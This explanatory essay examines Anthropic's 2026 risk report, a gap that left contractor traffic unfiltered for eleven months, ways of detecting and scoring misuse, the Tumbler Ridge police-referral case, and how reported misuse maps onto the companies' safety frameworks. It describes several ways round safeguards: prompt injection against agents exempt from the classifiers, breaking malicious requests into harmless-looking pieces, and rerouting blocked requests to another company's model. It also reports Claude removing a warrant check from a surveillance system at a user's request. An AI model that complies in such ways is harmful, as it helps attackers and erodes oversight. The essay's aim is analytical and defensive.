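Anthropic also rates the risk from novel weapons as low, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security practitioner, describes the uncertainty as substantial. Anthropic revised the threshold for this risk in May. The old wording covered any model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, even if it couldn't replace scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic says its models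 may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that uplift could have met the threshold. Mowshowitz considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also considers unusual routes to misuse, such as hijacking one of the AI agents that are exempt from the biological classifiers. An outsider might do this through a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. Part of its reasoning is that criminals could already profit by hijacking agents to get free use of a model, yet no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is some evidence that the attack is difficult. But a weapons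 group might need to hijack only a few agents, while a profitable business would need to hijack many of them reliably.

Model theft remains a larger gap in the safeguards. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that can exploit several unknown flaws together, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. Someone who stole a model could run it without the classifiers, so even excellent results on the jailbreak tests would not reduce this risk.

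### Eleven months without filters

The most important disclosure was that Anthropic had overlooked traffic from the outside contractors it pays to help train its models by conversing with them and rating their answers. The Next Web reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

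The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off two of the protective layers, blocking and logging, so nobody was warned about the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged.

Vetting contractors should have added another layer of protection, but Anthropic left it to the companies that supplied them. Many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them.

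In a separate incident affecting the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, which Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed off this access the day it learned of it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

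To find out whether anyone had abused the larger gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

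This evidence is useful but has two limits. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but not harmful conversations that the search missed. A malicious contractor could also have hidden among the red-teamers, whose job was to ask dangerous questions. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time.

Anthropic still considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Its threat model assumes that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks, which makes this conclusion plausible. But the conclusion now depends on assumptions about attackers rather than on a working safeguard.

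### How the gap changed the estimate

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic weighed its classifiers, later monitoring, access controls and bug bounty programme, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The gap was open at the time. The company now says the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has corrected the rating for that period to "low" (The Next Web).

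Anthropic made the correction because it had overlooked a route around the safeguards it tested, not because of new evidence about the models or a failed classifier test. It also concluded that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. This is probably the better reason for raising the estimate. The review found little sign of harm from this gap, but an organisation that overlooked one route for eleven months should be less confident that it has found the rest.

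Because the ratings are words, readers can't tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means that the estimated probability doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, while saying that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. A rating can therefore reflect both the estimated risk and the company's doubts about its estimate. Stating the two separately would make them easier to check, even if both were rough.

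Outside reviewers have examined only part of this reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, does not assess the section on chemical and biological weapons.

A drafter can reduce the chance of a similar failure by requiring a list of every route to a model, including those for contractors, researchers and exempt customers, with a named person responsible for each. Staff could then regularly test each route with prompts that the filters should block. The first such prompt on the contractor platforms would have gone through unblocked, so Anthropic could have found the problem in May 2025.

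## Finding and scoring misuse in real use

Even a developer that tests every route to its models will miss some attacks, so it also has to look for misuse after release. Its investigators must find a few malicious users among very many honest ones, decide what to do about them, and work out how much the model helped them.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, divides the work into six steps: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone, disrupting it, strengthening the safeguards and sharing the findings. OpenAI works in much the same way, and one of its published cases shows what happens at each step.

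OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT refused the developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that each had legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests the "gray zone". A filter that checked each request separately would have had little basis for blocking them.

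OpenAI's detection tools include classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). When a tool flags an account, trained staff review the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a deeper investigation. In the malware case, investigators saw someone refining the same code across several conversations and accounts, which suggested a continuing project rather than an occasional experiment.

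Attribution often depends on evidence from outside the model. The malware developer had posted signs of the work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups. In another case from the same report, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages for a known hacking group. A developer can enforce its rules without knowing who a user is. OpenAI banned a set of Korean-language accounts whose working hours and interests fitted North Korean hackers, but said it could not independently confirm who they were.

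OpenAI disabled all the malware developer's accounts and gave its industry partners technical details that could help them recognise the developer. Sharing such details matters because attackers often use several companies' models. A report from Anthropic helped OpenAI link an influence operation Anthropic had exposed to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

OpenAI says its safety teams also use these investigations to improve threat models, detection, policies and the behaviour of its models. Without these improvements, the next person to try the same approach would get the same help.

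A refusal or a ban may not stop the harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The campaign appears to have gone ahead without its help, which OpenAI learned only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports.

### Why most flags are false

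Malicious messages are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose users send a billion messages and one in a million is malicious. The detector catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Malicious messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 999,999 |
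| Not flagged | 50 | 998,999,001 |

The share of flags that are correct is:

950 / (950 + 999,999) ≈ 0.095%

About one flag in 1,050 is correct. If reviewers spent two minutes on each flag, they would need more than 33,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 17 people.

Catching every malicious message would add only 50 correct flags. Reducing false flags would help far more, but for half of all flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in a million harmless messages, one-thousandth of the previous rate.

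Fraud shows why that is difficult. People often paste a suspicious message into ChatGPT to ask whether it is a scam, and a scammer might ask the model to translate or polish the same text. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them.

Developers can do much better by looking at accounts instead of single messages. Suppose the billion messages come from 50 million accounts that send 20 each, and just 50 accounts send all the malicious ones. If reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags, and the detector's mistakes are independent, they will see practically all 50 malicious accounts and about 56 honest ones, so nearly half of the accounts they review will be malicious.

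In practice the mistakes aren't independent, because a crime novelist may set off the same filter every day. The rule would also miss someone who sends only one or two dangerous requests. But the calculation supports OpenAI's stated preference for studying patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. It also shows why human review has to come before any serious penalty.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

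Most threat reports describe a few striking cases. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader analysis of 832 accounts the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The 13,873 actions they observed covered all 14 tactics then in the catalogue and 482 of its more specific entries.

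Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, and nearly all of these developed malware. About 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

These figures describe what people asked Claude to do, which may differ from what they did overall. A skilled intruder might write malware with Claude and then move through the network by hand. People may also have used other companies' models for some of the work.

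### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score. It combines how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They then sorted the accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk.

Security teams traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any one of these is zero, the risk is zero, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic instead adds the elements because it wants to know which cases deserve attention, even when some of the evidence is missing.

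This table uses invented numbers to show the difference. Each element runs from 0 to 100 and has equal weight. The multiplied score is the product of the elements as fractions, converted back to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Invented case | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal builds working malware, no known victim | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
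| Novice accidentally creates dangerous code | 0 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Minor attacker gets some help and does some damage | 40 | 40 | 40 | 6.4 | 40 |
| Known criminal gets no help from the model | 90 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

The top two cases resemble examples that Guru and colleagues use to justify their method. Multiplication gives both a score of zero, even though the model helped someone produce something dangerous in each case. An investigator would want to know about the malware before it had a victim, and a safeguards team would want to know how a novice accidentally obtained dangerous code.

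But adding the elements also has a drawback, because the total can hide whether the model helped. The known criminal in the last row got nothing from the model, yet scores as high as the minor attacker whom the model did help. That is reasonable if the purpose is to decide whom to watch. Treating the total as a measure of uplift would be misleading, so a developer that publishes such a score should also publish its separate elements.

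### What the scores showed

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Attackers also shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, so attackers were not simply using it for more techniques.

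An attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. After removing skill from the total to avoid comparing it with itself, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28. Squaring this figure suggests that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the remaining elements. The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

Guru and colleagues conclude that investigators can no longer rely on skill or breadth to identify the most dangerous users. This is plausible, because a model can supply skills that its user lacks. However, the correlation between skill and danger may be weaker in the sample than among all users, because the sample leaves out unskilled people who did nothing dangerous, whom Anthropic had little reason to ban.

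Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The link may be partly circular, since Anthropic gives such late-stage activities the highest risk weights in its scoring.

The only case that Guru and colleagues describe as reaching 100 is an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. They stood out for the software they built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This software let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and decide what to do next without waiting for a person.

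ATT&CK had no category for an agent that directs a whole attack or chooses its next move in real time. An analyst could therefore classify every action in this campaign correctly and still produce a record much like an ordinary attacker's. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing stages, and Anthropic is developing ways to detect this behaviour in the meantime.

### Limits of the 832-account study

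Anthropic selected these accounts from a larger group of banned users because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques, so the sample probably underrepresents brief or well-hidden misuse. The sample also comes from one company, and the attackers may have chosen Claude for particular tasks. Since 80% of them misused Claude Code, the results may apply less well to a company without a popular coding agent.

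Changes in detection make the rise from 33% to 56% particularly hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 attackers used Claude in each half of the year, with 350 in the riskier group both times. If Anthropic banned 40% of each group in the first half, riskier attackers would make up 35% of its bans. If it then banned 90% of the riskier attackers and still 40% of the others, their share would rise to about 55% without any change in the attackers.

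Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. They also say the number of attackers using AI is growing, but percentages of a selected sample can't establish that. More capable models could also have raised the scores by contributing more to each attack. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would not mean attackers had become more ambitious.

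The study is still much better evidence of what Anthropic's investigators encounter than a handful of anecdotes. A developer repeating it could test one explanation for the increase by running the same version of its detector on data from both periods.

### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI mainly publishes case studies. The June 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* had ten cases, and the October edition reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. This number is a poor measure of how much misuse there is, because a "network" can be a few accounts or a large criminal operation. Anthropic also publishes case studies, including a September 2026 report that covers seven areas of harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

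The companies have made quite different claims about how much AI helps attackers.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the cyber operations it disrupted used new tactics or that its models gave attackers "novel offensive capabilities". Attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. Google had also reported mostly productivity gains in January 2025, but that November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries had moved beyond those gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Google's executives described this change with different degrees of confidence. Joyce, who leads the group, wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

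Google's claims became stronger in 2026. Its February report emphasised productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google also announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a *zero-day exploit*, code that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google said that discovering it may have prevented this. In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly automating their attacks.

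| Publication | Main evidence | Claim about AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Case studies of banned accounts | No novel offensive capabilities in the cyber cases |
| Google, November 2025 | Google's analysis of the wider threat landscape | New AI-enabled malware in active operations |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Case studies of scams and influence operations | AI-generated content did not by itself determine reach |
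| Google, May 2026 | Incident response, Gemini and Google's research | Industrial-scale use, and a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 832 banned accounts | A growing share of higher-risk users |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each company can see. OpenAI's investigators start from activity on their own service and often can't confirm what happened afterwards. Google also draws on Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations, so it can find malware in use even if the attacker never used Gemini.

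The companies also use different standards for what counts as help. OpenAI's statement about novel capabilities does not rule out considerable uplift, because a gang that uses familiar techniques much faster can attack more victims. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and a model could do that without inventing a new technique. A statement that attackers gained nothing novel is therefore weak evidence that a model falls below the threshold.

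Developers could make their reports easier to compare by using the same categories. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it sorted the malware developer's activity into categories of AI misuse that Microsoft had published in February 2024.

### Large operations with little help from AI

A campaign can do a lot of damage even if AI contributes little to it. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian influence operation in Latin America and rated its impact Category 5, the highest for any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

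The operators ran a sham research centre that employed real people in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they apparently produced much of its published work themselves, without knowing who was behind the centre. On a scale like Anthropic's, this operation would score high for actor and impact but perhaps low for the model's contribution. A drafter who saw only the impact rating could easily overestimate that contribution.

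OpenAI found a similar pattern on social media in its February 2026 report. Some AI-generated posts reached tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch reached almost nobody. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

Investigators often have to estimate impact from what the attackers write about themselves. One fraud network, probably based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to pose as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Its messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. Criminals may exaggerate to impress their bosses, so investigators who base a score on these claims should record how certain they are.

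### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Developers sometimes find signs that a user may hurt someone and must then decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI has a much higher threshold for telling the police than for closing an account. Its handling of one case in Canada led to lawsuits and a public argument about what that threshold should be.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. Reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

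On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in and around a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) put the number of injured at about 25. In October, Jung (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean news site iNews24, put it at 27.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says OpenAI had a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. Seek Your Sounds reports that, according to the province, the company asked for the RCMP's contact details a day later.

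The ban did not prevent the attack, and it also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account and gave it to the police.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Jung counts another 37 lawsuits from victims, families, students and school staff. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police and that executives chose only to close the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. No court has yet established how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

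### How OpenAI changed its rules on telling the police

When OpenAI closed the account, it looked for an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. It has kept those terms, but under the newer criteria, reviewers can find such a risk even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help reviewers with difficult cases.

Some of this work began before the shooting. O'Leary's letter, dated sixteen days after the attack, says OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". It also says the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered under the new rules. OpenAI evidently came to think its old rules were too narrow, but the letter doesn't mention searching closed accounts for users who would now qualify. A developer that lowers its threshold should consider such a search, because the older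 cases may include people who are still dangerous.

After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use to flag possible violence. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and less practical information about weapons to users it believes are under 18. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations with people who keep fixating on hurting someone.

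A lower threshold for reporting conversations to the police would let them combine more worrying conversations with information the developer doesn't have, such as earlier visits to the same address. But far more people write about violence than commit it, so a lower threshold will also send police to the homes of people who were venting or writing fiction. OpenAI has said it avoids overenforcement partly because such visits can be distressing.

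A referral can have serious consequences before a court has decided anything. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested the farmer and held him for 54 days. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction, they could matter to both sides. A referral rule should therefore specify which parts of a conversation the developer hands over.

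Jung points out that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks, which gives developers an incentive not to look. Jung proposes that companies settle in advance who makes the decision and on what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter afterwards.

### What the referral figures leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many cases reviewers had considered, which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges. The number could reflect more threats, better detection or the looser criteria.

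Reporting is far more routine for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires companies to report when they become aware of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. That averages about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of referrals for violence in the third quarter. Reviewers can often recognise illegal images from their content alone, but to refer a threat of violence they must predict what someone will do, so the ratio doesn't show how much more common one danger is than the other.

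OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including particular figures. The most useful would be the number of accounts that reviewers examined for possible violence, the share they referred to police, and what the police found. A rough count of referrals that turned out to be false alarms would also help outsiders judge whether the threshold for referral is set correctly.

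## Comparing the listed harms with the misuse observed

A drafter can use threat reports to check whether a developer's documents cover the right harms. They can sort the reported misuse by kind of harm, look up each kind in the safety frameworks and usage policies, and work out why any are missing. Some omissions are oversights, but others are justified.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (training rival models on Claude's outputs).

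Anthropic says that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report therefore can't show how common each kind of misuse is. It describes nine influence operations, six cases involving conventional weapons and only one involving fraud, but this doesn't mean that weapons misuse is more common than fraud. The report is much better for finding gaps in the listed harms, because one well-documented case is enough to show that people misuse a model in a particular way.

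The seven areas also overlap. Anthropic lists a lone hacktivist under cyber operations, but the hacktivist used the stolen data to build a service for looking up a political movement's supporters by name, which is also a form of surveillance. An Iran-linked user who compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces appears under surveillance but would fit equally well under weapons. A drafter should give such cases two labels, since a document might cover only one of the harms.

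### One case from each area

Anthropic's most detailed cyber case concerns an operator whose methods match those of Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain time by exposing an attacker's tools, but this automation removes much of that time.

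Anthropic traced an influence operation involving about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The articles' political positions seemed to depend on who was paying. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the sites, but the operation drew little attention from real people.

In the main surveillance case, a consultant in Mali who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the system because it runs on local models.

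In the fraud case, a studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting once they ran out of messages. The studio also hired real people for video calls. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary roleplay app, so no single conversation revealed the deception.

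In one biological case, Anthropic describes a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The scientists appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Claude's classifier blocked their requests. The platform the scientists used to reach Claude then added a feature that sent such requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm, and the same research could help people develop vaccines.

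A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon in service.

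The largest distillation campaign came from operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The main victim is Anthropic, but distillation can also harm others, including customers whose stolen account credentials are used to pay for the traffic. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call attention to the problem, but according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, three US security agencies also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week.

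### The seven areas against the documents

The table compares these areas with the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The last column covers the three companies' usage policies.

| Area | Anthropic's thresholds | OpenAI's thresholds | Google's thresholds | Usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | None | High and Critical | One critical level | All three forbid attacks on others' systems |
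| Influence operations | None | None | One exploratory level, for manipulation | Anthropic bans deceptive campaigns, OpenAI bans election interference and all campaigning, and Google bans misleading claims about elections |
| Surveillance | None | None | None | Anthropic bans tracking people and building tools for it, OpenAI restricts biometrics and profiling, and Google bans tracking without consent |
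| Scams and fraud | None | None | None | All three forbid them |
| Biological misuse | Two, for known and novel weapons | High and Critical | One critical level for all CBRN weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI name biological weapons, while Google relies on general rules |
| Conventional weapons | None, though weapons research is an example under another threshold | None | None | Anthropic and OpenAI forbid developing them, while Google relies on general rules |
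| Distillation | None | None | None | Anthropic bans it without permission, OpenAI bans it for competing models, and Google doesn't name it |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies have rules on all seven areas. The three safety frameworks cover far fewer. Biological misuse is the only area with a threshold in all three, and four areas have no threshold of their own in any. In their documents for regulators, Anthropic adds cyber offence and OpenAI adds manipulation, which narrows the gap a little.

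The severity tests explain most of the empty cells. Even if each of the 25,000 people on the dating apps had lost $500, the total would be $12.5 million, or just over 1% of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. OpenAI's test is based on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so monitoring a whole country's phones would not directly count towards it. The harm comes later, if the security services use the monitoring system to find and detain people. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented such detentions in Mali, but nobody could say how many of them a piece of software made possible.

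Another reason influence operations are hard to fit among the listed harms is that most of them reach few people. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. Four of the eight scored one or two. The highest, at four, was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast its material daily on an FM radio station. The station already had listeners, so its reach is a poor measure of how persuasive the model was.

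### Where the wording misses the case

A threshold may address the right kind of harm but the wrong kind of user. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, and its threshold for novel ones concerns models that can replace world-leading specialists. Neither fits the scientists in the September report, who already had the training and wanted faster help with planning, analysis and writing.

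One customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also allowed most of the work in two other cases, which involved toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons.

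A threshold for models that greatly speed up a trained scientist's work on dangerous agents could close this gap, but any model that is a good research assistant would cross it, and most of the people it helped would be doing legitimate work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that vetting users is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. That makes sense, because scientists who would misuse a model differ from legitimate ones in who they work for and what they plan to do, and no test of the model can measure either.

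In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to bottlenecks to scaling attacks, fits Anthropic's cases better than anything in Anthropic's own voluntary policy. None of the attacks in the September report depended on an entirely new technique, but Anthropic found single operators handling dozens of victims at once. The lone hacktivist pursued 42 targets and got into at least 14. These results also depended on the attackers' skill and the software they built around Claude, so they don't prove that the model alone would meet OpenAI's threshold, but they would be a strong reason to test whether it does.

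The same cases expose a weakness in thresholds that depend on automation. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate, and says a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. A threshold that covers only attacks carried out without human help could miss these break-ins.

Frameworks also tend to focus on a developer's newest and strongest models, but nearly all of the reported misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which was distillation, involved the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. A researcher working on bird flu spent weeks with two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic considers this a success, since the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. But the case also means that a developer has to keep monitoring its older models for as long as it offers them.

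Distillation doesn't quite fit the wording either. For known biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protection against harm through "usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Someone who distils a model uses the product to make an approximate copy, without stealing the weights. Anthropic's research suggests that the copy can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, and that it lacks Claude's safeguards. If that is right, large-scale distillation is a route to the severe harms already on the list, and the framework should name it alongside theft.

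Small differences between usage policies also affect whom they cover. Anthropic forbids people to "build, improve, or enhance" surveillance tools, which clearly covers the consultant in Mali, who wrote the software but may never have spied on anyone. Google's rule against tracking people without their consent fits the intelligence service better than it fits the consultant.

### The Grok images and other outside records

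Claude could not generate images during the period Anthropic's report covers, so the report could not include a case like that of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people used to make thousands of sexual images around the start of 2026.

xAI already had a safety framework but, as Bengio and colleagues observed, such frameworks give little emphasis to images of this kind. The case would not have met OpenAI's severity test either, although it does have one feature that OpenAI's criteria look for: the harm is hard to undo, because a victim can't recall every copy of an image.

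xAI's terms lacked a rule on images of adults, and better drafting could have supplied one. The terms already forbade images of children, so xAI needed better safeguards to prevent those. Before release, testers could have exposed both problems simply by asking the tool to undress photographs of adult volunteers and counting how often it complied.

Anthropic's terms had the same gap on images of adults in November 2025. Anthropic now forbids creating these images and bans "tools designed to produce" them. The timing is consistent with a reaction to Grok but doesn't prove one.

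Public databases of AI incidents can reveal misuse of products from companies that publish no threat reports. These databases draw heavily on the press, so they probably share the bias of the media reports that Marchal and colleagues collected. In those reports, manipulating opinion was the most common goal and cyberattacks hardly appeared. But a developer's investigators can see someone preparing an attack that never becomes news. If a harm appears in only one kind of record, a drafter should first ask who could have seen it.

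### What no developer sees

A developer sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and another model to make profile pictures. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, draws a similar lesson from the chikungunya case, in which the request went to another company after the first refused it.

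Intermediaries also hide a great deal from developers, and in each of the following three cases, counting suspicious accounts would give the wrong number of suspicious people. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that keeps no record of what people write. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The hacktivist used stolen credentials for a month, so the traffic seemed to come from their legitimate owners.

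Developers also know little about what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic says it may see an influence operation while the operators are planning it, but cannot follow it once it goes live. A platform in Malaysia that sold fake engagement recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures because they came from the platform's own software.

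The largest gap is misuse of downloaded models, which no company can monitor. Several operations in the September report had moved part of their work to local models. The system in Mali runs entirely on them, and a Chinese military researcher connected one to targeting software built with Claude. Anthropic learned of these models only because the same people also used Claude.

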